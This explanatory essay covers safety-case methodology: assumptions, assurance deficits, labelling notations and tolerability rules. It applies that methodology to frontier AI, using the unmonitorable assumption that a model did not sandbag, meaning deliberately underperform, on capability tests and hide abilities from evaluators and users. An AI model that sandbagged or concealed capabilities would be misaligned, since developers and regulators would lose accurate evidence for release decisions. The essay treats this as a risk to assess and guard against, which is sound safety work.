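# Assurance deficits and safety-case assumptions that cannot be monitored

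## Safety cases and the assumptions they rest on

A safety case uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and military equipment, usually before a decision to build, license or operate the system. Much of the literature repeats the UK Ministry of Defence's definition. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ASEMS guidance for the ministry's own projects, takes it from Defence Standard 00-56: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for one application in one environment. The definition is limited to one application and environment because a system that is safe in one place, such as an insulin pump used at home, may not be safe in another, such as a hospital ward. Every safety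 case also rests on assumptions for which it offers no evidence, and some of these could be false for years without anyone noticing.

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins), and researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard developed the theory behind them in the 1990s. Before that, a company in energy, petrochemicals or transport mostly had to show that it had followed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push developers to assess the safety of the whole system. Rules are also based on how earlier systems failed, so they help less as new systems depart from old ones. A safety case therefore has to include the reasoning as well as the test results.

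It is hard to say whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who work at York themselves, found little empirical evidence of what safety cases deliver, and the main study of their effectiveness relied on a literature review and interviews with practitioners. Critics add that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. Much of the method described below is meant to address this second criticism.

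### A small example

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues work through a safety argument for a hypothetical insulin pump. Their top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Five narrower claims support it, each stating that the design adequately controls one risk to the patient: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection or allergic reaction. They then split the claim about low blood sugar according to when the pump can deliver too much insulin: during the steady background dose, during the extra dose at meals, or while someone primes the pump. They keep splitting claims until each is narrow enough for an engineer to support with a particular document, such as a test report or a design analysis.

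Those documents are the evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next, and its main step here is that if the design controls every hazard, the pump is safe.

Engineers usually draw a safety case's argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at York in the early 1990s, rectangles represent claims, circles represent references to evidence, and parallelograms represent the reasoning between levels. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from Adelard, uses different shapes and points its arrows the other way. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds a more substantial difference in emphasis. In CAE, authors are expected to explain at length why each step holds, while GSN puts more weight on the overall structure of the argument. (An "assurance case" is a safety case broadened to cover other properties, such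 as security.) A clear diagram in either notation can still contain a bad argument.

### What counts as an assumption

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's reference document for GSN, distinguishes claims, evidence, context and assumptions, which people mix up in ordinary speech. A claim is a proposition that the author asserts and that can be true or false. In a finished case, it is supported by further claims or evidence. Evidence is the information or artefact that the author offers in support. Context specifies what a claim is about. For the pump, it includes the design documents, the types of patient and the list of hazards. An assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that the author needs to be true but does not support within the case.

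A common example of an assumption is "All hazards are completely and correctly identified", which Hawkins and colleagues attach to the step from "every hazard is under control" to "the system is safe". The GSN standard uses almost the same sentence as its example of an assumption. Nearly every argument that proceeds hazard by hazard relies on some version of it, whether or not anyone writes it down. In the pump example, the list of five hazards is context, and the assumption is that the list is complete. Even if the engineers controlled all five perfectly, the pump could still kill someone through a hazard that nobody thought of, and testing against the five might not reveal it, however extensive the testing was.

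Under the GSN rules, an assumption attached to a step also applies to the whole argument below that step. An assumption is load-bearing if the main safety claim would fail were the assumption false. The assumption that the hazard list is complete is a clear example.

In an aviation example from Rushby, an engineer argues that some part of an aircraft is safe in the air, safe on the ground and safe in transition between them, and concludes that it is safe. The argument works only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation. Although the rest of the argument hardly makes sense without this assumption, Rushby argues that it is logically much like the other statements, because the conclusion needs all of them to be true. A false assumption therefore does the same damage as a false claim. CAE comes close to this view in practice, since assumptions can go in "side claims", which *Automating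 Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes as additional justification or assumptions in support of an argument. An assumption differs from other claims, then, in how little support it is given, which is why GSN has a separate symbol for it.

Reviewers often accept an unsupported statement because they expect the evidence to come later. According to Ministry of Defence guidance, a safety case will rely on several assumptions early in a project, before trials have produced results, and evidence can later replace them. For assumptions that evidence cannot replace, ASEMS tells projects to have people with direct knowledge of the subject review and agree them early, for instance through a separate list of data and assumptions. This is sensible, but expert agreement is a weak substitute for evidence, because informed people can review a false statement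 and still find it acceptable.

### Gaps and doubts

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true. The Ministry of Defence defines it more narrowly, as confidence and evidence that a system has met its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues define an assurance deficit as "any knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence", and every real safety case has such deficits.

One example is a piece of software that must always return a value. Nobody has run a control flow analysis, which traces the paths the program can take, so nobody knows whether it contains an infinite loop. Running the analysis could strengthen the claim by finding no loop, or disprove it by finding one. An assurance deficit is therefore a gap in knowledge, and filling it can support or undermine the safety case. Looking for deficits is useful because engineers could search indefinitely for evidence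 against a system, and the gaps show them where to start. Engineers can also grade deficits by how likely such counter-evidence is and how much it would damage the argument.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it without showing it to be false. If a patient in a trial of the pump receives an overdose while using it correctly, that rebuts the claim that overdoses cannot happen. If the testers turn out to have tested last year's software, that undercuts the claim, which may still be true although the test report no longer shows that it is.

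Safety engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but doing so systematically and keeping a record of it is a newer idea. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of building safety cases, asks engineers to look for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail, and to record in the finished case how they answered each one. This is meant to counter confirmation bias.

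A residual doubt is one that remains after investigation and that somebody knowingly accepts, whereas an assurance deficit can exist without anyone being aware of it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group allows authors to leave residual doubts visible in the final diagram.

### Risk and confidence

Risk is easy to confuse with confidence in a safety argument. Risk is how likely the system is to do harm and how bad the harm would be, while confidence depends on how good the grounds are for believing the argument's conclusion. Hawkins and colleagues found that mixing the two produced long, rambling documents whose weak points reviewers could easily miss. They proposed writing two linked arguments instead. The safety argument deals only with hazards and how the design controls them, and the confidence argument gives the grounds for believing the safety argument, including its assumptions.

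If engineers run another thousand tests on the pump's software and every one passes, they have better grounds for thinking that the pump is safe, but it still has the same faults, if any, as before. Better evidence raises confidence, but it lowers risk only when somebody acts on it by repairing a fault or restricting how people use the device. Conversely, a backup sensor can make the pump safer before anyone has collected evidence that it does.

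Claims about risk are often probabilities themselves, so it is easy to confuse them with the confidence we have in them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. Such forecasts of hers have been wrong one time in twenty, so she can add that she is 95% confident in this one, a figure that describes the reliability of her forecasting rather than the weather.

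The same writers point out that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The developer can make a strong claim, for example that a system poses no cyber risk, and accept less confidence in the argument. Or it can claim only that the probability of harm above some level is below some figure, which is easier to support. Someone deciding whether to release the system needs to know both the claim and the confidence in it, because a very low risk figure can mislead on its own. If the engineers calculated the pump's failure rate from the five listed hazards, the figure is conditional on the list being complete.

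### Why AI developers took them up

Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, lack the established practice that other industries rely on. The aviation guidelines for software, for example, set out 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. A safety case suits this situation because the developer must show an outcome but can choose how to show it.

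By 2024 several developers had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards if those thresholds are crossed. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted 16 companies that had committed to publish one before the AI Action Summit of 2025, and four that had already done so. Following its own framework shows only that a company kept its word, whereas a safety case would also have to argue that the thresholds are in the right place. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each included something like a safety case in their plans for more capable models. In 2024 AISI, the UK government institute now called the AI Security Institute, announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it would sketch safety cases for systems more advanced than any that then existed, with a focus on autonomy and loss of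 human control. It acknowledged that anyone writing such a case would have to make assumptions about experiments that nobody had yet run.

The first arguments proposed for AI safety cases were inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Barrett and colleagues examine one about cyber misuse, in which the developer claims that the system would give attackers no useful help with conventional attacks, even with its safeguards removed, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. If a system does have the capability to cause harm, the developer can instead argue that it controls the system well enough to prevent harm, or that the system can be trusted not to cause it. In 2024, AISI considered arguments from capability tests sufficient for severe risks such as irreversible loss of control, because the models of that time fell well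 short of the capabilities required. It expected that much more capable models might need a different type of argument.

Inability arguments are attractive because a developer can test capabilities before release. But treating low scores as evidence of inability assumes that the system did its best. If the system was sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperformed on the tests, the scores are weak evidence of what it can do, and the main claim of the safety case loses its support.

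Some assumptions can be monitored in use because there would be detectable signs if they were false. Hawkins and colleagues consider the possibility that a patient tampers with the insulin pump, so that it no longer matches its design documents. Checks inside the pump would very probably detect the change and sound an alarm. Engineers can often arrange something similar by tying a claim to a measured quantity with a threshold, which they call a safety performance indicator. It is much harder to find an indicator for sandbagging, in which a system conceals an ability from its evaluators. The system may go on concealing the ability from its users, and a year of harmless operation would not distinguish a system that lacks the ability from one that has not yet used it. Before release, the developer can argue from how it trained and tested the system that the system is not sandbagging. After release,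 the developer may have no measurement that would reliably come out differently if this assumption were false, which would make the assumption unmonitorable.

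## Finding assurance deficits and deciding which are tolerable

Engineers can't decide what to do about an assumption until someone notices that the safety case depends on it. The author may have taken it for granted and left it out of the diagram. In 2009 Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed a systematic way to search for such gaps. They went through the six steps engineers commonly use to build a safety argument and asked how confidence could be lost at each one.

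### Searching the argument step by step

The six steps come from Kelly's 1999 doctoral thesis. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, illustrates them with a simpler version of the insulin pump. First, the engineer claims that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Second, the engineer defines the claim's terms: which pump, what counts as routine, and how safe is adequate. Third, the engineer chooses a strategy for supporting the claim, here addressing the hazards one at a time. Fourth, the engineer states what that strategy takes as given, here the list of hazards. Fifth, the engineer writes a narrower claim for each hazard. The engineer repeats these steps for each new claim until it is narrow enough to support by citing a piece of evidence, which is the sixth step.

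Hawkins and Kelly borrowed their search method from hazard studies of process plants, such as chemical plants. In these studies, a team works through the plant's drawings and combines a few standard words, called guidewords, with each important quantity. "None" and "flow" prompt the team to ask what would happen if nothing came through a pipe, while "more" and "pressure" prompt it to ask what would happen if the pressure were higher than intended. The guidewords are deliberately crude so that people ask about things a familiar drawing would not bring to mind. Hawkins and Kelly applied five of them to safety arguments: "none," "more," "less," "as well as," and "other than."

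At the pump's fourth step, the engineer relies on the list of hazards, and the words apply roughly as follows. Under "none", the engineer checks that a list exists and that the argument names the hazards instead of only referring to "credible hazards". Under "less", the engineer asks what the list leaves out. In Hawkins's example, the hazard log covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, but it omits reactions to the materials, which patients were known to have from experience with earlier pumps. "More" and "as well as" lead to entries that do not belong, such as a hazard that only a larger hospital model has, which would draw effort away from the real ones. "Other than" covers the chance that somebody attached the list for a different pump.

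At the sixth step the engineer cites a test report. The report may not exist (none), or the testers may have skipped one of the ways the pump delivers insulin (less). They may have mixed corrupted results with sound ones (as well as), or tested a different version of the software (other than). "More" reveals few problems here because extra tests seldom weaken a claim, though they can make the important tests harder to find. Hawkins and colleagues complain that authors put material into safety cases "just in case" without explaining why it is relevant.

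Guidewords are much better for finding where knowledge could be missing than for supplying it. "Less" prompts an engineer to ask whether the list is missing a hazard, but somebody has to know about allergic reactions to identify them as the missing hazard.

### How much a gap matters

A thorough search finds more assurance deficits than any team could close, and for many of them engineers could keep producing evidence indefinitely. Hawkins and Kelly therefore judge the impact of each deficit in two stages. They first ask how much the affected claim matters to the risk position, the overall case that the system's risks are under control. They then ask how much the missing knowledge matters to that claim.

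An important claim can have a gap in its support that matters little. The pump's safety case claims that the design document describes the real pump, which is important because otherwise the argument is about a different device. Among the gaps in support for this claim, Hawkins and colleagues list the possibility that the word processor corrupted the document. This gap matters very little because nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and tests on the finished pump would expose a serious mismatch. An engineer who considered only the importance of the claim would waste weeks investigating the word processor. The missing control flow analysis, which could reveal an infinite loop in the software, may be a more serious gap. If the software calculates doses, the claim that it always returns a value is important and has little support without the analysis.

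With the impact settled, Hawkins and Kelly put each deficit into one of three classes:

- An intolerable deficit leaves so much doubt about so important a claim that the developer must deal with it, whatever the cost.
- A tolerable deficit is one the developer may leave open, provided that closing it would cost too much for the confidence gained.
- A broadly acceptable deficit is too small to need further work.

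The classes follow the way British regulators sort risks. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* lists the regulators' categories as unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and applies them to all risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". This makes the categories easy to apply to missing knowledge, which is hard to measure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, first set out the approach for nuclear power. HSE later reported that regulators were increasingly applying the approach to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same limits.

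In the tolerable class, a company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It must add a further safeguard unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk that the safeguard removes. HSE bases its guidance to inspectors on what the courts have required of companies. The test looks stable. HSE published the framework in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001 and is now reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it said in June 2025 that it had no intention of changing the framework's principles.

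Hawkins and Kelly's counterpart for knowledge is "as confident as reasonably practicable", or ACARP, which means the developer keeps gathering evidence until the next piece would cost too much for the confidence it adds. Running the missing control flow analysis would clearly be worthwhile, because it could settle an important question at a modest cost, but hiring a fifth reviewer for the pump's design document probably would not.

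The analogy between risk and doubt is loose, because a regulator can express a limit on risk as a chance of death per year, but doubt has no such familiar unit. Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence can in principle be quantified as the probability that a claim is true, but they rely on expert judgment and leave the numbers to people who find them useful. Whether a deficit is tolerable is therefore a matter of opinion, and the people who decide often work for the company that wants to sell the system.

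For autonomous systems, even the acceptable level of risk is unsettled. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent one without autonomy. Their method leaves others to define "sufficiently safe". This is a reasonable division of labour, but an engineer can follow the method faithfully and still not know how much doubt to tolerate.

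### Four ways to respond

Hawkins and colleagues suggest four ways engineers can respond to a gap they cannot leave as it is. They can change the design, for example by adding a hardware backup where it is impractical to show that the software has the properties it needs. They can change how people operate the system, for example by limiting the conditions of use. They can change the safety argument by adding an independent source of evidence. Or they can produce more evidence for the confidence argument, perhaps by running functional tests over more of the software.

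More evidence raises confidence in the claim, while a backup or a restriction reduces the harm that could result if the claim is false. For instance, a mechanical limit on how much insulin the pump can deliver in an hour provides no evidence about the software, but it reduces the harm a software fault can do.

Closing every deficit is impossible, so Hawkins and colleagues also need a rule for when to stop. The effort spent on a deficit should reflect the risk that experts judge it to carry. Under the template, the safety case's author can tolerate a deficit only by showing that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the argument is not very sensitive to the deficit, or both. The pump example makes both arguments for the word processor.

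The University of York's current guidance, *Managing assurance deficits*, divides the options slightly differently from the university's 2011 scheme. It keeps changes to design and operation, merges the two kinds of extra evidence into generating information to "fill the knowledge gap", and adds accepting the risk as a separate strategy. In the 2011 scheme, toleration is a judgment about whatever remains after engineers have worked on a deficit. Listing acceptance as a strategy helps because choosing it becomes a visible decision that someone can be asked to defend. It is also the cheapest option, which makes it tempting. The guidance limits its use by requiring that deficits never present an unacceptable risk, but engineers must still decide where that limit lies.

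The York guidance also allows restrictions to change over time. A manufacturer might at first supply the pump only to hospital wards, where nurses can watch for problems, and allow home use once ward use has shown how the pump behaves. The manufacturer gains confidence from operation without exposing anyone to intolerable risk. This works only if operation produces information about whatever was in doubt.

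### Looking for weaknesses while the design can still change

All of this helps less if engineers start looking for deficits only when the system is finished. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident, concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss. He found the actual safety case full of errors and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hawkins uses the Nimrod review and criticisms by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson to identify three habits that spoil safety cases: looking only for supporting evidence, writing the case after the design is complete, and treating it as paperwork. He thinks engineers already have the notations they need and should improve how they work.

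His 2025 method keeps Kelly's six steps but requires developers to look for challenges after each level of the argument, before writing the next. A challenge is close to what other writers call a defeater, except that developers can raise one before they know whether any evidence supports it. The pump's developers do this when they have written only the main claim and three hazards. By then they already know about the allergic reactions, and they can see that the design document may not match the manufactured pump, that a patient may modify the pump or use it in ways the user's guide does not describe, and that the hazard log may be incomplete.

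Companies more often leave the search for assurance deficits to a reviewer who reads the finished case. Hawkins objects that developers then have no reason to think about how their own argument could fail, and that the case only describes the design when it might have helped improve it. He would still keep the independent review, because outsiders can bring counter-evidence from elsewhere and notice assumptions that nobody wrote down. He tells developers to concentrate on challenges that could genuinely threaten the case, and he accepts that at some levels they will find none.

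Hawkins gives five ways to deal with a challenge, and accepting the risk is not one of them. Developers can rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, or write a confidence argument. They can also write an operational argument, which the people who run the system later support with evidence such as training records and audit reports. The fifth way is to monitor for counter-evidence once the system is in use.

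Two arguments address the possibility that the hazard log is incomplete. A confidence argument covers the qualifications of the people who compiled the log and the care they took, and an operational argument covers a scheme for users to report new hazards. Using both is sensible because even a careful process can miss a hazard, and reports of any injuries or near misses it causes give engineers a chance to catch it. Even many years without such reports, however, would not prove the log complete.

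The handling of tampering in the pump example shows how much depends on the developers' judgment. In the 2011 version, Hawkins and colleagues tolerate it as a remaining deficit, relying on the pump's internal checks and the absence of any reports. In the 2025 version, the developers see no credible way to modify the pump, and their tests before release support this, so they mark the challenge as defeated. The later answer is stronger only if the testers tried everything a determined patient might try. Hawkins wants developers to keep a record of defeated challenges, which lets a later reader reopen the question.

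It is not yet known whether the method produces safer systems. Hawkins demonstrates it on a simplified pump and leaves validation on more complex examples and with independent developers to further work. For now, the case for looking for deficits early rests on the plausible point that a design costs less to change before it is built.

### When nobody can sell the missing knowledge

The procedure works less well for an assumption that cannot be monitored, such as the assumption that an AI system was not sandbagging when it scored badly on tests of its ability to help with cyberattacks. This assumption is easy to find by applying "other than" at the sixth step, since the tests may have measured something other than what the system can do. The impact is also easy to judge. The whole inability argument depends on the assumption, so this gap cannot be broadly acceptable.

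ACARP should then help to decide whether the deficit is tolerable. At first the developer can spend money on reducing it by studying how it trained the system, repeating the tests under different conditions and paying outsiders to try to draw out hidden abilities. Research may add to these options. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) identifies extensions to conventional methods that could help reduce the gaps in assurance for autonomous AI systems.

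But suppose the developer has gathered all the available evidence, doubt remains, and no further test, however expensive, would give a different result if the system were hiding an ability. Another test would add no confidence, so any cost would be out of proportion to the benefit. Read mechanically, the rule implies that the developer is as confident as reasonably practicable and may leave the gap open. It would accept a disastrous gap because nobody can fill it, just as it accepts a trivial gap because filling it is not worth the money.

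ALARP is less exposed to this problem because a company can nearly always pay to reduce risk a little further, if only by running the plant more slowly or shutting it down. At some point, though, it may be unable to learn more. The intolerable class is meant to catch gaps that no argument about cost can excuse, so the outcome depends on whether experts put this gap in that class, and the cost of evidence cannot help them decide.

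Part of the stopping rule still applies if it is read more broadly. Hawkins and colleagues compare the risk of a deficit with the effort spent on addressing it, and a redesign addresses a deficit as much as a new test does. The developer can therefore still weigh the effort a safeguard requires against the harm it would prevent if the assumption were false. This is a better question, but the developer has to answer it with little idea of how likely the assumption is to be false.

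The conditions for tolerating a gap are hard to meet for sandbagging. With the pump, the absence of tampering reports is some evidence that patients do not tamper, because somebody would probably notice if they did. The absence of sandbagging reports is very weak evidence if the system would leave nothing to report. The developer also cannot show that the argument is insensitive to the gap when test scores are its main support. A second set of tests does not add an independent source of evidence if those tests also need the system to do its best, because both sets then share the same weakness. Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to check for this kind of shared deficit.

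That leaves redesign, restriction and acceptance. Hawkins and colleagues recommend the hardware backup when engineers cannot practicably show what they need to know about the software. An AI developer could similarly put a separate filter between the system and its users to block help with attacks, whether or not the system can give it, or could offer the system only to customers it has vetted. With either measure, the developer plans at least partly as if the assumption were false.

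Restrictions on such a system would be harder to lift than restrictions on the pump. Under the York guidance, a developer relaxes restrictions as operation reduces the uncertainty that led to them. The developer might learn a lot about its customers and its filter from a year of vetted use. But if it then lifted the restrictions because nothing had gone wrong, it would be accepting the original risk while knowing no more about the assumption than it did at release.

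## Labelling assumptions that have no evidence behind them

A developer that can learn no more about whether its model sandbagged can still write the assumption down and mark it as unsupported. Safety engineers have several marks for this. Some mean that the author will provide evidence later, and others mean that the author is asking the reader to accept the assumption without evidence. The wrong mark can therefore mislead a reader even when the assumption is true.

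### Marks in Goal Structuring Notation

In GSN, an author draws an assumption as an oval with the letter A beside it. Under the *GSN Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, attaching this oval to a claim means the author asserts the claim only in a context where the assumption is true. If the insulin pump's safety case has the assumption "the list of hazards is complete" attached to its top claim, the author has asserted only that the pump is safe if the list is complete. People easily drop the "if" when they copy the conclusion into a summary.

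In GSN, an author cannot attach support directly to an assumption. Arrows with solid heads show support, and SCSC allows them to start only from a claim or a strategy, the symbol for a step of reasoning. If evidence becomes available, the author has to redraw the assumption as a claim. Until then, any grounds for believing it belong in a separate confidence argument.

A justification is drawn as an oval with the letter J, and SCSC defines it as "a statement of rationale". It explains why the author thinks a claim or step is acceptable, for example because an industry standard permits the approach. It does not change the claim's meaning, and it applies only to the element beside it, whereas an assumption applies to the whole argument underneath. This makes it easy to mislabel an assumption as a justification. For example, "Capability tests are an accepted way to show inability" reads like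 a reason for choosing a method, but the method works only if the model performed as well as it could. A reader who sees a J will probably not ask how much of the case would fail if the statement were wrong.

The third mark, a hollow diamond under a claim or strategy, means that "a line of argument has not been developed". It suits the missing control flow analysis of the pump's software, because the engineers know which analysis to run and can remove the diamond afterwards. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls claims that still lack evidence "aspirational". It warns that they can become self-fulfilling prophecies if the people producing the evidence look only for support, and it asks for a critical review to prevent this.

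In Goal Structuring Notation, a diamond marks a claim whose support has yet to be developed. Using it for the claim that a model is not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) would mislead readers if no decisive evidence is expected. The letter A, which marks an assumption, is more accurate, but it looks the same beside a trivial assumption about the mains voltage as it does beside an assumption the whole case depends on.

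### States in the common format

The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), from the technical standards consortium Object Management Group (OMG), is a common format that lets software tools exchange safety cases written in different notations. The latest approved version that OMG lists is 2.3, from October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026. Every SACM claim has one of six states, and SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* gives GSN equivalents for four of them.

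| State | What the author declares about the claim | GSN equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The default: the author puts the claim forward, and readers can expect support for it | ordinary claim |
| needsSupport | Further argument or evidence has yet to come | undeveloped claim |
| assumed | The author takes the claim to be true and offers no support | assumption |
| axiomatic | The claim is true as it stands and needs no further argument | justification |
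| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim | none given |
| asCited | The claim takes its state from another claim that it cites | none given |

Claims are "asserted" by default, so an unsupported claim that the author forgets to label has the same state as a claim with a complete argument under it. A reviewer who searches the file for "assumed" and "needsSupport" will find only the gaps that the author labelled.

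Converting a case from GSN can also make a statement stronger than its author intended. An author might write "the industry standard permits this approach" as a justification, to explain a choice. Conversion marks the sentence as axiomatic, meaning that it needs no further argument, although a regulator might well want one.

OMG's states apply to the steps between claims as well as to the claims. This helps with sandbagging, where the doubtful part is the step from "the model scored badly" to "the model lacks the ability". An author can label that step as assumed without also labelling the test scores that way, since nobody disputes them. The author can also attach a further claim about how much confidence the step deserves.

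None of the six states distinguishes an assumption that nobody can check in operation from one that could be checked but hasn't been, so both are labelled "assumed". OMG's draft text for version 2.4 would let users define their own states and record how strongly they believe an argument, so a team could add a state that makes this distinction.

In eliminative argumentation, a method from John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a safety-case author lists reasons to doubt a claim and gains confidence by ruling them out. Each answer can raise new doubts, so the argument has to stop somewhere. The author can end a branch with the words "assumed OK", which means accepting the point without arguing further. Readers can then find where the author chose to stop, which is harder when a branch ends without a label.

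All these marks let the author assume almost anything, but the SCSC guidance is stricter. SCSC asks that any assertion made without evidence be self-evidently true to practitioners in the field, and that readers be able to trace each assumption to its source. The familiar assumption that the list of hazards is complete fails the first requirement, since few experienced engineers would find it self-evident for a new system. "The model did not sandbag" also fails, because specialists can reasonably doubt it. Under this guidance, neither statement should remain in a finished case marked only with an oval.

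### Simplifications that everyone knows to be false

Engineers also rely on statements they know are untrue. An engineer calculating how often the insulin pump will fail might assume its parts fail at a constant rate. Real parts wear out, but ignoring wear makes it easier to see which part contributes most of the risk.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) distinguish assumptions from "felicitous falsehoods". People accept an assumption for the sake of reasoning, and it may or may not be true. A felicitous falsehood is a deliberately inaccurate simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand and whose inaccuracy helps people see how the system works. Their account of understanding draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

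Whether a simplification is true enough depends on the decision. A constant failure rate may be good enough for a pump that patients replace after two years but quite wrong for one they keep for ten. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the safety case to include a supported claim that each simplification is true enough. They also tell safety-case writers to search for simplifications, because these tend to go unnoticed in a calculation or in the way an argument divides a problem.

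The label fits some statements about capability tests, such as "The tests measured everything the model can do." This is almost certainly false even if the model performs as well as it can with the testers' prompts, because users may find better ones. If the developer has some idea how much better those prompts could be, it can allow a margin and argue that the statement is true enough.

"Assumed" is a more accurate label than "felicitous falsehood" for the statement "the model did not sandbag". Calling it a felicitous falsehood would imply that somebody had estimated the size of the error and found it acceptable. The statement may be completely true, or it may be so wrong that the scores are no guide to what the model can do, and the developer cannot choose a margin without knowing how much the model held back.

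### What the decision-maker does not understand

Labels help only if the person approving the release understands what they refer to. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming less likely, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write the documents. A safety case may no longer be fair evidence that its authors understood the system.

They ask the decision-maker to write a personal statement of why their understanding is good enough for the decision. The statement includes a register of what the decision-maker does not grasp. For each item, the decision-maker states how well they grasp it (not at all, only its role in the case, partially or fully) and whether their decision depends on grasping it.

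An executive might know what a test is for but not how it works. If only the result matters to her decision, she records the gap and leaves it alone. The method's term for this is "felicitous ignorance". If she only partly understands an assumption and the decision depends on it, she can learn enough to close the gap, rely on someone else and state why that person deserves her trust, or decline to decide. To find items for the register, Barrett and colleagues suggest going through the case with guidewords, much as Hawkins and Kelly did.

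The register is stricter than a symbol in a diagram because the decision-maker has to respond to every serious entry. But it records failures to understand, and the executive may understand the assumption that the model is not sandbagging without knowing whether it is true. She could honestly answer "fully" to the first question, and the register would give her no reason to stop. Relying on her evaluation team would not resolve the doubt, because they may know far more than she does about how the tests work, but none of them knows for certain whether the model was hiding something. This kind of doubt has to appear in the safety case itself, as an assumption or a residual doubt, where other people can see it.

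### One assumption written out twice

Here is the assumption in its bare form, as it might appear in an oval:

*A1. The model did not sandbag on its capability tests.*

A reader can do little more than agree or disagree with this. The table below expands the same assumption into a full entry. The format is illustrative and does not come from any standard, and the developer and its findings are invented.

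| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The model did not deliberately perform below its ability in the cyber tests before release. |
| Label | Assumed, load-bearing |
| What depends on it | The claim that the model gives attackers no useful help. The decision to release the model without a filter for cyber requests relies on this claim. |
| Why nobody can observe it in operation | A model that hid an ability from testers could also hide it from users. A year of harmless use would look much the same whether the assumption was true or false. |
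| Argument for it | The team found nothing in training that rewarded low scores, and further training on similar tasks raised the scores only slightly. A separate confidence argument gives the details and the objections. |
| Owner | The head of capability evaluation, who can withdraw the assumption without the product team's consent. |
| What would reopen it | Somebody catches a similarly trained model sandbagging. A new test method produces much higher scores. A user gets help that the scores implied the model could not give. The developer retrains the model, or the review date passes. |

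The most useful field is probably the one that states what depends on the assumption, because it connects a doubt about testing to a decision that somebody can change. An executive who sees that the case for releasing without a filter relies on A1 has a reason to ask what a filter would cost, which the bare version doesn't give her.

The assumption's owner needs to be a person with the authority to act. An owner who also runs the launch will be slow to withdraw the assumption, because doing so means delaying their own product. A committee is not much better, since each member can expect another to raise the alarm.

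The last field needs careful reading because if a user got dangerous help from the model, that would show that the test scores were too low, but it might not show whether the model had sandbagged or the testers had missed something.

Entries like this take time to write, and a large safety case may contain hundreds of assumptions, so it is sensible to write them only for assumptions whose failure would undermine the safety argument. If authors had to write an entry for every assumption, they would soon paste the same text into each, and people would stop reading them.

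### Whether labels change decisions

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. In his 2009 review, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems, which was responsible for the first two phases of the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". One of those hazards was a fire starting where fuel could reach a hot-air duct, which he considered the most likely cause of the accident.

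The gaps were on record, but according to the review, BAE Systems did not disclose their scale at the meetings where it handed over its work. The Ministry of Defence's project team signed off the work, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without having read the reports. The project team later classed the fire hazard as tolerable, on grounds that Haddon-Cave thought plainly inadequate.

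The labels "open" and "unclassified" were accurate, and anyone who read the reports could have counted the hazards that carried them, but nobody insisted on closing those hazards before signing. The later reclassification is just as worrying, because it removed the warning without changing the duct. A developer could do the same with an assumption about sandbagging by changing its label from "assumed" to "accepted" shortly before a launch.

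An unmonitorable assumption may be even easier to ignore than an open hazard on the Nimrod. Engineers could have investigated the duct, so "open" marked work that somebody could do. People stop noticing a warning that never changes, and the sandbagging assumption may keep its label for as long as the model is in use.

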